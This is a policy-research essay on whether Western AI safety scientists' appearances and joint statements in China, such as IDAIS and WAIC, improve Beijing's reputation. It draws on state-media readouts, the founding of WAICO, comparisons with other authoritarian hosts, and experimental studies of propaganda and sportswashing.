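On 24 July 2025 Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-man Politburo, received Hinton, Yao, Schmidt and Mundie. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's published English summary of the meeting, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city and says he wants a governance framework to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". Hinton, "along with fellow AI leaders", praises Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and AI governance.

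Readers cannot tell from this who praised what. A polite remark from Mundie, for example, could be mistaken for Hinton's opinion. Concordia AI quotes a fuller account of the meeting, in which the guests also stressed that the opportunities "come with challenges" and that progress had to be balanced with safety. The English version omitted the guests' caution but kept their compliments and Chen's own reference to safety.

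Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference. The readout of that meeting was closer to what Hinton says in public. According to the readout, he warned that AI poses several safety risks and must remain under human control, and added that it is a promising area for cooperation between all nations. Neither readout specified which risks were discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of control, since he talked about it repeatedly in his speeches that week.

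In July 2026 Chen met Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and reward. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap*, Chen invited Sutton to align his research more closely with the city's strengths in talent and innovation, and Sutton reaffirmed his commitment to "understanding intelligence and sharing it with the world." He also promised to deepen academic exchanges and explore new approaches to AI education. In the readout, Sutton does not praise Shanghai, and neither man mentions safety.

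The wording is formulaic. In the same week's summary, Shanghai's mayor has similar exchanges with the prime minister of Thailand and the head of the UN Development Programme, who both look forward to closer cooperation. Diplomats presumably discount such wording, and readers who follow Chinese politics may too.

I think the Sutton meeting is a problem for the legitimation argument, because it had nothing to do with AI safety. Shanghai would have had a Turing Award winner to show off that summer even if no safety researcher had come. Critics who blame safety engagement for giving Beijing prestige should therefore count only what it adds to the prestige Beijing gets from other eminent visitors. Hinton is more famous than most of them, so he adds some, but less than the volume of coverage suggests.

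### How Tsinghua has publicised the panel and the statements

A week after the Sanders panel, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published its own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The main facts match those in the American reports, including the names of the four experts and their shared fear of uncontrollable AI. The institute described Xue's idea of "safe zones" in more detail than most American outlets did. Under this idea, researchers from the two countries would work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly.

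The differences are mostly in emphasis. American reporters covered the speakers' alarming estimates of the odds of catastrophe and much of the dispute over the invitation. The institute reported neither, and its account left out the Treasury secretary's objection. It wrote of a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars", which makes a panel of four people speaking for themselves sound more like a declaration.

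The institute's account also gave more space to Chinese regulation, which Xue described as quick to adapt and based on cooperation between government and industry instead of "adversarial oversight". It left out Xue's admission to Sanders that the system had some weaknesses, and their exchange about controlling online information. This is selective, but a university press office promoting its own dean would do much the same anywhere. The account most likely benefits Xue, his institute and China's model of AI governance, and it doesn't credit the Party or any of Xi's initiatives.

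Tsinghua has also publicised the IDAIS statements more readily than the national press. After the fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the Tsinghua institute IIIS announced the result in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Another Tsinghua institute, AIR, reported the contents in Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Its article included the warning that, on present trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, and the signatories' call for countries to defend themselves together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse.

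A photograph in the second article shows Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in the front row with Bengio and Russell. The picture surely helps Tsinghua's reputation with students and scientific peers. But Yao and Zhang helped found the series, so the university isn't relying only on other people's standing. This kind of publicity would worry a critic of Tsinghua's military ties much more than a critic concerned about the Chinese government's image.

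Scientists can also tie a statement to a state programme themselves through their choice of venue. In 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the signatories in Shanghai, launched a research network on AI development and governance. They issued their joint statement at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations in the Belt and Road Region, according to AIR Net (2025). The Belt and Road is China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad.

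### Chinese hostility to safety proposals in 2026

In 2026 the Chinese state often reacted with hostility to safety scientists' proposals, which suggests that these scientists are not simply useful to Beijing. Before the talks with Washington that autumn, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, who reports the warning, thinks officials have concluded from American export controls that Washington might use AI safety, as it used national security, to justify restrictions. In September the foreign ministry called proposals to slow AI development "fearmongering", and state media called them a Cold War playbook.

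Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, took a different line that month. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao argued that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, and as evidence quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the need to act immediately against the risks of human-level AI. Xiao, too, was quoting a foreigner in support of a policy, but the article first appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and the policy was a dialogue that both governments had already agreed to hold.

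Beijing's response to a proposal seems to depend on what Beijing would have to give up. Calls for international cooperation and human control fit what Chinese leaders already say, so state media can quote them freely. A slowdown, or red lines that foreigners could verify, would constrain Chinese developers. This might explain why Gu reported the Shanghai statement's warning but not its demands, though one short article is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, scientists can make their statements less useful as publicity by asking for something specific that the Chinese government would find hard to grant.

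Official documents could also cite a scientists' statement to support government policy, but such citations are hard to find. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), comes close. It cites Ya-Qin Zhang on the need for research to define red lines, but as an individual expert. A 2026 Chinese commentary, which Sinocism published in translation, instead quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a report by the UN's scientific panel on the dangers of AI. It accused "certain countries" of using governance to protect their competitive advantage. The UN is a better authority than 32 scientists for a government that wants to help write international rules, and Beijing can quote the UN without inviting any scientists.

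Some of the scientists' concerns may have reached Chinese leaders without publicity. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* believes Xi's conference speech in July 2026 was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, but isn't sure he meant what safety researchers mean by it. If IDAIS had any influence on that wording, it probably came through private meetings rather than newspaper coverage. The organisers say the officials who heard the 2024 red lines in Beijing were enthusiastic.

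## What do authoritarian governments gain by hosting AI conferences?

A government can shape much more by hosting a conference than through state media, which have to work with whatever foreign visitors say or sign. The host draws up the guest list, so it can leave out its critics without publicly refusing them. It also decides which subjects get a session, who shares the main stage with the leader, who speaks in a side room, and what the closing text says.

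The host can also supply the footage of the event. The United Nations' *CHINA / AI CONFERENCE GUTERRES* (2026), a four-minute video of the Secretary-General speaking at WAIC, consists of footage from the organisers, who required an on-screen credit. It opens with Xi Jinping's arrival and ends with the group photograph. But a host can't write its guests' speeches or make them attend.

### How WAIC grew

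The first WAIC, in 2018, was mostly about business. Executives from Google, Amazon and Microsoft attended, and Amazon and Microsoft announced they would open research branches in Shanghai, according to the South China Morning Post's *China urges AI elites to unite in ‘global village’*. The co-organisers included China's economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees internet censorship.

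In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to WAIC's name. As the rank of the Chinese speakers rose, attendance rose too, based on the totals in China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) and the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) and *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

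| Year | Visitors | Invited guests | Countries represented | Most senior Chinese speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72,000 | no figure | more than 40 | Liu He, vice premier |
| 2024 | over 300,000 | more than 1,300 | more than 50 | Li Qiang, premier |
| 2025 | over 350,000 | 1,572 | 73 | Li Qiang, premier |
| 2026 | over 400,000 | 1,568 | 102, including international organisations | Xi Jinping, president |

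The visitor totals for the last two years come from Zhu's *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (2025) and China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). All these figures are official or from state media, and they don't always agree. For 2025, Xinhua reported guests from "more than 30" countries, while China Daily reported 73. The jump to 102 in 2026 is partly because the organisers changed what they counted.

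The number of invited guests barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and the number of Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates fell from 12 to 11, but the politicians who attended were different. In 2024 the leading foreign guests included the president of Brazil's supreme court and Dilma Rousseff, a former Brazilian president who now runs a development bank in Shanghai. In 2026 the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand came, while few big American technology firms did.

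WAIC is also a trade fair. In 2026 it had 1,117 exhibitors and 158 forums, and buyers said they intended to spend about $3 billion. Safety drew some of the scientists, but it was a small part of what most visitors came to see.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

TechNode reported that Hinton spoke at the same 2025 opening where Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). If sharing a stage with a famous safety scientist made the proposal more attractive, the effect was slow to appear. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country formally announced it would join until July 2026. The delay is only weak evidence that Hinton's presence didn't help, since governments rarely commit to a body before they have a treaty to sign.

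On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, 29 states including China signed WAICO's founding agreement. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Thirteen are in Asia (SESEC counts Russia there), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe. Many, such as Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar, have authoritarian governments, but Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa also signed. Brazil sent a cabinet minister, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

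No member of the G7 or the European Union joined. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India decided to stay out. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament in September that it had an invitation and would consider it alongside its other commitments (MDDI, 2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke at WAIC, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list. Neither are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have their own AI ambitions. Many governments evidently felt able to send a representative to Shanghai without signing anything.

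Eight more countries signed at the end of July, after the conference. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that six of them, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed through diplomats already posted to China. So Beijing didn't need the conference or any laureates to get those signatures. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, but the organisation was not yet fully operating.

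A council of members will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's three priorities are helping poorer countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Safety is among its general aims, but none of the priorities involves testing AI systems. SESEC leaves open whether members will get a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards.

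### Xi's speech and a statement without signatures

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi's keynote offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system that 30 countries could use, and centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League.

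Risk was the second of his four themes. He wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. A foreign scientist could agree with the safety measures and have no view on the complaint, but the ministry's account presents them as one proposal.

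The closing text was a chair's statement, which a host issues in its own name. It is worded as what "the Conference" noted and recognised, and it lists no signatories. The full version, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, has fifteen points. Four are mainly about danger: keeping AI under human control, prudence by leading developers, limits on what AI agents may decide, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. None includes the outside checks that the IDAIS scientists called for in the same city a year earlier.

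The timing casts doubt on that wording. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) summarised the text early in the afternoon of 17 July, Shanghai time, a few hours after the opening ceremony. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) dates the High-Level Meeting on governance to the next day, so the statement can't be a record of what governments concluded there. Hosts often draft closing texts in advance, and delegations may have seen this one. But participants weren't asked to sign it, so they couldn't show disagreement by refusing.

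Chinese commentators have since stressed the text's importance. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026) summarises an article, published by Xinhua in August, in which Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general, sees a new framework for global AI governance in the fifteen points.

Other hosts have got governments to sign a declaration. At India's AI summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed one, according to The Peninsula's *Global AI summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). China itself hosted a forum of Asia-Pacific economies in Chengdu a week after WAIC opened, and APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) is written in the name of the members, including the United States. Such a text is more valuable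 to a host because others had to accept it, but that also tends to make it blander.

### What António Guterres gave and what Beijing reported

Guterres, the head of the UN, attended the WAICO signing and spoke at the opening the next morning. In his speech, which the United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026) gives in full, he thanked China, called WAICO the "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi launched in 2023, and described China's open-source strategy as an enormous success. His praise was much warmer than anything the Shanghai readouts attributed to Hinton or Sutton by name.

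He also told the audience that human rights must be protected and that humans must control every life-and-death decision. He asked for support for a global AI fund and for a UN network to build AI skills in developing countries, and China would be an obvious backer of both.

Chinese accounts made the praise sound stronger. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. Because the article is about WAICO, "the table" appears to mean WAICO. Xinhua left out his next sentence, in which he said that the table had now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN process.

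China's foreign ministry merged Guterres's speech with those of the three national leaders into a single paragraph, saying that all four "echoed" Xi's proposals. The ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) went further and said that Guterres "fully endorses" the propositions in Xi's keynote. He may have said so in private, but his published speech doesn't mention the keynote.

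Guterres also toured the exhibition. State television filmed him turning over a sheet of paper to see how a robot would react, according to Zhang's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Explores China’s AI Innovations at WAIC*.

Guterres's visit is stronger evidence for the first two premises of the legitimation argument than the coverage of the scientists is. But the UN deals with China on almost everything, so very little of the standing China gains from his visit depends on AI safety.

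### Whom is the conference for?

Specialists disagree about what authoritarian governments gain by hosting AI conferences, and the answer affects how much Western scientists matter. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan writes that policymakers in Washington will dismiss Xi's lines about respecting every civilisation, but that "they are not the target audience". Beijing's offers are for countries without leading AI laboratories, which make up most of the world. She doubts the documents will convince anyone that Beijing would put equality ahead of its own political preferences.

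George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, mostly agrees about the audience. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), he says the speech signals to developing countries that China can be a reliable partner. He also sees WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks China is using WAICO to compete with the United States over governance and to get developing countries to depend on Chinese technology. China's earlier attempts to set up similar bodies have not gone especially well, and she wants to see broader membership before she is convinced by this one.

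Two other contributors identify different audiences. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, says officials on stage used careful language that Chinese companies will interpret as guidance. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks Xi gave risk more prominence because a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares international concerns. She says Beijing might want to impress people such as the researchers and former heads of state who called for AI red lines in 2025.

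Lu's reading best supports the legitimation argument. If Beijing wants credibility with people who worry about AI, their attendance helps it. State media do at least want foreigners to read about the guests. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), an editorial also issued as an English press release, cites applause in the hall as proof that the world embraces Chinese solutions. It also mentions a speech by John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner best known for his work on algorithms, not safety.

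On Costigan's reading, the scientists matter much less. A minister in Lusaka or Vientiane deciding whether to join WAICO will probably look at the training places, the price of Chinese models and the country's other dealings with Beijing. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) makes the related point that China's bid to lead on governance would attract little support without models that people around the world want to use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released one such model, Kimi K3, just as the conference began. The model probably did more for China's standing that week than any visiting laureate did.

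### Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Moscow

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has held a Global AI Summit in Riyadh since 2020. The kingdom wants investment, foreign expertise and a reputation as a serious AI country, as part of its plan to depend less on oil. The summit's slogan is about AI for the good of humanity, and some sessions cover ethics, but much of the programme is about business and government uses of AI.

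The kingdom has since gained a seat in a Western-led body. Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future* reports that it joined the Global Partnership on AI, which the G7 launched and the OECD hosts, and that the authority behind the summit led the effort to join. It is hard to say whether the summit helped. Schaefer describes WAICO as a counterweight to this partnership, so both camps have been willing to admit authoritarian members.

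Publicity from such events can also backfire. At an investment conference in Riyadh in 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Much of the foreign commentary focused on how few rights Saudi women had by comparison.

Abu Dhabi has relied more on research. It founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019, hired its president from Carnegie Mellon and offered students full scholarships. EMNLP, one of the main academic conferences on language technology, met in the city in December 2022. Abu Dhabi wanted scientists to see it as a place to work, and safety had almost nothing to do with its appeal to them. It has largely succeeded, since the university now ranks high in counts of papers at leading AI conferences.

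Some researchers objected to holding EMNLP in the Emirates because the country criminalises gay sex, so gay colleagues would be taking a personal risk by attending. Their objection was about attendees' safety, not the government's image. EMNLP gave its host much less control than WAIC gives Beijing, because academic reviewers choose the papers and an international scientific society invites the speakers. The Emirati government got the visitors and the association with them, but it did not get a closing statement.

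Russia's main AI conference is AI Journey, which Sberbank, the country's largest bank, has run since 2019. Vladimir Putin speaks there every year. Its original aim was to present Russia as a modern AI power that foreign specialists would want to work with. Foreign attendance fell after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly out of disgust and partly because of legal risk. The United States put Sberbank on its Specially Designated Nationals sanctions list that April, so an American who helped with the conference might have broken the law.

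AI Journey continued without Western guests. Putin used it in 2023 to attack Western AI models as biased, and in 2024 to announce an AI alliance with partners from the BRICS countries. Safety was a minor theme both before and after the Western guests stopped coming. Russia lost contacts and prestige abroad without them, but Putin still had his yearly platform at home.

### The charge of reputation laundering

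Critics call it reputation laundering when a government uses respected guests or events to distract people from its abuses. Human rights groups have long made this charge about Saudi spending on sport, and research on sports events gives some idea of whether it works. The charge fits an AI conference only if the host has a bad reputation with an audience whose good opinion it wants, and the event makes that audience care less about the abuses.

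Saudi Arabia wants Western money and staff, but the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi drove many executives away from that year's investment conference. Many returned within a year or two, which suggests that business opportunities did more to bring them back than panels on ethics did.

The laundering explanation fits WAICO less well. Most of its members already had good relations with Beijing, and several have worse human rights records than the Chinese institutions that AI scientists argue about. Beijing is offering the governments of Belarus and Myanmar services and a vote in a new organisation, not cleaning up its image with them. A critic can still object that this spreads China's way of governing AI, but that is a different complaint from laundering.

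Defenders of attendance reply that every host wants prestige. Rishi Sunak wanted it from Bletchley. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that the New Delhi summit attracted tens of thousands of people and the heads of the big technology companies, and that India got the American delegation's signature on the summit's declaration even though the delegation's leader said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

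This reply is correct, but it doesn't address what the prestige might help to hide. Liz Truss could attack the Bletchley guest list in the British press before the summit opened, but a Chinese politician who thought WAIC was whitewashing the police could not do the same. A foreign guest is therefore less likely to hear the case against the host while in Shanghai.

The other reply is that if scientists refused every venue under a repressive government, many students and researchers living there would rarely meet the leaders of their field, because travelling abroad is often difficult for them. In 2018 Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, in Montreal. The organisers of ICLR, another leading conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly so that Africans could come. Some researchers objected because Ethiopia criminalises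 gay sex, as others later did about Abu Dhabi. The pandemic then moved the meeting online.

The weight this reply deserves depends on the event. If scientists had boycotted EMNLP in Abu Dhabi, local students would have lost a week with hundreds of specialists discussing technical papers. Chinese students lose very little if a scientist declines to sit in the front row for Xi's speech but still attends the workshops.

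## Does outside endorsement change what people think of a government?

The third premise of the legitimation argument is that some audience comes to think better of the government. No published study seems to have tested this for an AI safety dialogue, a joint statement or a scientist's appearance at WAIC. Political scientists have run comparable tests on propaganda videos, state visits, a football World Cup and women's quotas in parliament. Each resembles AI safety engagement in some way, but none closely.

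### Foreigners who praise China on camera

McNamee and Liang's *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?* comes nearest to answering this question. They ran survey experiments with about 4,800 people in China and the United States, who watched videos of someone describing how free and safe life in China feels and praising its political model. The researchers randomly assigned each viewer an American or a Chinese speaker. American viewers found the American speaker more persuasive, but Chinese viewers were no more impressed by the American than by the Chinese speaker.

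So a Western speaker does help with a Western audience. But the speakers in these videos praised China's political system, which Hinton and Bengio have not done in any IDAIS statement. The experiment compared two people giving the same favourable message, so it didn't test the effect of a Westerner warning that AI might kill everyone.

In a larger and more realistic study, *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some people's feeds included clips by pro-China influencers, some included clips from Chinese state media, and the rest had nothing about China. Each extra minute of influencer clips improved opinions of China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media worsened them by about half as much. The most damaging clips criticised the United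 States or showed off Chinese power.

In this study, whether the influencer was Chinese or Western made no significant difference, which seems to contradict McNamee and Liang. McNamee and Liang's design is better for isolating the messenger's effect, because real influencers of different nationalities also make different videos. Incerti and colleagues found that the most persuasive clips were about modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. If that is generally true, footage of a famous visitor admiring robots at the WAIC exhibition may improve China's image more than any document the visitor signs.

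The biggest effect was found in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in 19 countries. One group watched four videos from the Chinese state channel CGTN, and another watched four from American government broadcasters such as Voice of America. A third group saw two of each, and a control group saw nature videos (Domino Theory). In the control group, 16 per cent preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54 per cent of people who had seen the Chinese videos (The Diplomat, 2024).

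A 38-point jump is very large, and it probably overstates the effect of state media in ordinary life. The participants answered just after watching one side's case, which they had not chosen to watch. Incerti and colleagues cite related research which found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it.

The researchers' explanation is that foreigners warm to an authoritarian system when they think it governs better than democracies do. An AI safety event could encourage that belief if it left viewers thinking that China has AI under control and America does not. On the Sanders panel, Xue Lan described Chinese regulation, which might have had that effect on some people. The IDAIS statements are much less likely to have it, because according to them nobody has the problem under control.

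Rhee, Crabtree and Horiuchi (2021), in *Perceived Motives of Public Diplomacy Influence Foreign Public Opinion*, argue that public diplomacy works less well, and perhaps not at all, on people who suspect its motives. Americans already suspect China's motives, which should limit what Beijing can gain from American readers by quoting a scientist next to one of its own initiatives.

### State visits and a World Cup

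The experiments above showed people the message directly. Outside a laboratory, most people never see it, so studies of real events are a better guide to the total effect.

Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021), in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, used Gallup polls that happened to be under way when a foreign leader arrived. They compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with those interviewed in the five days after. Across 86 visits to 38 countries, with 32,456 respondents, approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the rise lasted about 20 days. Fourteen of the visits were by Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping.

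The gain depended on publicity. Approval rose by 3 points when the press had covered the leader's public events, but did not change after the 17 visits for which the researchers could find no such coverage. This is evidence against the idea that joint statements sway the public, since even the Chinese press gave the Shanghai statement little coverage. Even if one adult in fifty heard about a statement and each of them became ten percentage points more likely to approve of China, national approval would rise by only 0.2 points. To detect that reliably, a pollster would need to interview close to a million people before the statement and another million after it.

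Goldsmith and colleagues also found no sign that the host leader became more popular at home, even when an unpopular leader received a popular guest. In Shanghai the Chinese government is the host, so this is some evidence that foreign guests don't raise its standing with its own public. The study didn't measure what people in other countries thought of the host, which is what the sponsors of a World Cup care about.

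Gläßel, Scharpf and Edwards, in *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, surveyed more than 2,000 Germans just before the 2022 World Cup in Qatar and again just after the opening ceremony, before Germany had played. Qatar gained almost nothing directly, as Germans did not think better of its influence, its technology, its ability to organise things or its treatment of workers and gay people, although they became more positive about the situation of women in Qatar.

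The indirect effects were larger. Respondents viewed the Arab world more favorably, became more critical of how German media reported on Qatar, and were more likely to oppose boycotts of autocratic hosts. On Twitter, complaints shifted almost overnight from FIFA and Qatar to hypocritical reporting. A campaign against an AI safety scientist's trip to Shanghai could produce the same irritation.

*The limits of sportswashing* (Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the way people hear about an event affects their view of its host. Shortly before the same World Cup, 14,017 people in eight European countries read one of three short texts, about human rights in Qatar, about its efficient organisation, or about the tournament alone. On a seven-point scale, those who read about efficiency rated Qatar as a host about three-quarters of a point higher than those who read about human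 rights. The human rights text had the stronger effect of the two. Both texts had less effect in Germany and Sweden, where most people already thought badly of Qatar's record, than in Hungary and Romania, where media ownership is more concentrated.

The study did not measure legitimacy directly. Its measure combines views on whether giving Qatar the tournament was reasonable, whether Qatar would organise it well, and whether Qatar's reputation would improve. A person could agree with all three and still think the Qatari government is bad. The study also never showed anyone two texts at once, although doing so would be closer to how people follow the news.

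Still, it suggests that publicity for a Chinese guest or event can lower China's standing as well as raise it. Much of the American coverage of the Sanders panel was about the objections to it. An American who learned of the panel from Fox News or the Washington Post's editorial board may well have thought worse of China afterward. The risk to worry about is in countries where the only coverage is friendly, perhaps supplied by Xinhua.

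### Opinion inside China

*Praise from the International Community* (2022), a study of how Chinese party media quote foreign experts, argues that the quotes are meant to make the Party's policies look legitimate at home as well as abroad. The evidence above suggests that they may do little at home. The videos that McNamee and Liang showed in China had no more effect when they included foreigners, and the visits that Goldsmith and colleagues studied did not improve public opinion of the host leaders.

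Visible success abroad is more likely to help Beijing. Tan, Steinberg and McDowell, in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, ran three survey experiments in China and argue that a government gains public support when its attempts at global economic leadership succeed and loses it when they fail. If AI works the same way, the Chinese public might give their government credit for founding WAICO, but they would be crediting diplomacy, not any scientist's visit.

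Critics can make a stronger argument from the finding about failure than from the one about praise. If a poorly attended summit would embarrass the government in front of its own people, attending spares it that embarrassment, whatever the visitor says on stage. But WAIC invites so many guests that Chinese viewers would notice only a very broad boycott.

In some survey experiments, people who hear foreign criticism of their country become more likely to disapprove of what their government did, but in other circumstances they rally to the government. Chinese editors do not seem to regard all foreign criticism as dangerous, since the People's Daily reported at least 228 instances of international pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. A scientist who raises Xinjiang on stage in Shanghai therefore can't be sure whether a Chinese audience will turn against the government or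 rally to it, and the remark may not be broadcast at all.

### Officials and experts

An IDAIS statement probably reaches thousands of people, compared with billions for a World Cup, but its readers include regulators, ministers' advisers and the heads of laboratories. An effect on opinion far too small for a national poll to detect could matter if it were concentrated among these readers.

Research on women's rights gives the best idea of how people in other countries respond. *Gender Quotas and International Reputation* (Bush and Zetterberg 2020) begins with Rwanda, where an earlier scholar had observed that the ruling party's policies for women let diplomats in Kigali overlook its abuses. Critics of AI safety engagement fear something very similar. The paper's experiments with citizens in Sweden and the United States found that quotas for women in parliament improve an autocracy's reputation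 for democracy and make people more willing to send it aid.

Researchers later ran a similar experiment with 108 people who work in foreign aid and democracy promotion, about half of them Swedish. Each compared six pairs of imaginary countries, all described as not politically free. A law giving women equal rights to property and jobs made respondents 23 percentage points more likely to judge a country the more democratic of the pair. A parliamentary quota for women raised that likelihood by 10 points, and letting opposition parties compete raised it by 43. The equal-rights law also increased support for aid, but the quota did not, apparently because respondents doubted that autocracies implement quotas in good faith.

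A reform can evidently win over professionals even if it leaves a government's hold on power intact. The sample was small and only 12 per cent of those invited took part, but the effects are large. They carry over to AI only in part, because these professionals were responding to a law the government had passed, whereas an IDAIS statement does not commit the Chinese government to anything. Their scepticism about quotas also suggests that specialists discount measures they consider cosmetic, and people who work on AI governance usually know a good deal about Chinese surveillance already.

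Sometimes a government need only win over one well-placed person, a change that no survey of public opinion would pick up. An article in the Journal of Democracy recounts how Pier Antonio Panzeri, an Italian member of the European Parliament who chaired its human rights subcommittee, came to praise Qatar as a "reference" for human rights. But Belgian police later arrested Panzeri on suspicion of taking bribes, so he is a poor example of what prestige can do. Qatar has denied wrongdoing.

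### What polls add

China's image abroad has considerable room to improve. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, and in the median country just over a third of people had a favourable view of China and just over half had an unfavourable one. Pew also found that about half of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, somewhat more than a third trusted the United States, and about a quarter trusted China.

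The poll shows no sign yet that engagement with Chinese scientists since 2023 has persuaded the world that China is a responsible steward of AI, but it can't rule out that China's figure would have been even lower without that engagement.

Trends in opinion of China are no easier to interpret. CSIS, an American think tank, noted in a feature on the 19-country experiment that views of China had been declining overall. In Pew's 2025 survey, they were more favorable than the year before in many countries. The Shanghai statement could not have caused that improvement, because Pew finished its interviews before the scientists met in Shanghai that July. Donald Trump's return to office is a likelier cause, since opinion of the United States fell in many of the same places.

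### Does a better opinion do harm?

The fourth premise is that the improved opinion leads to something bad. Bader and Loughlin (2026), in *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, complain that research on the appeal of autocracies often assumes that what a government broadcasts gains it influence, without explaining how. The critics of AI safety engagement likewise don't explain how the improved opinion would cause harm.

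Public opinion shapes foreign policy on some questions. Goldsmith and colleagues cite studies that connect it to decisions on trade, foreign aid, military bases and joining military coalitions. Bader and Loughlin give the example of Malaysia, where part of the political elite had welcomed Chinese infrastructure projects but voters worried about debt and sovereignty. After the 2018 election, the country suspended and renegotiated some of them. Governments can lose votes over prominent issues like these, but few voters anywhere have a view on which company supplies the police with cameras.

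Experiments that measure both a country's image and support for policies toward it usually find that the image is easier to change. In *Is Gender Diplomacy Effective?*, 1,241 Americans saw either an all-male or a gender-balanced version of the United Arab Emirates' national council. The balanced council made people view the country more favourably but had weaker effects on support for security cooperation with it. In the TikTok experiment, influencers did increase support for trade and security cooperation with China, although that result was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

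Critics have at least three harms in mind, and the evidence differs for each.

People assume that outside endorsement helps suppliers sell surveillance systems abroad, but nobody seems to have checked whether it has ever decided a sale. The buyers are interior ministries, police forces and city governments, who care about crime, unrest, price and financing. Ecuador began installing a Chinese-built network of police cameras in 2011, twelve years before the first IDAIS meeting. Respectable foreign partners might still make a supplier easier for a buyer to defend today, especially in a democracy where journalists and courts can ask questions.

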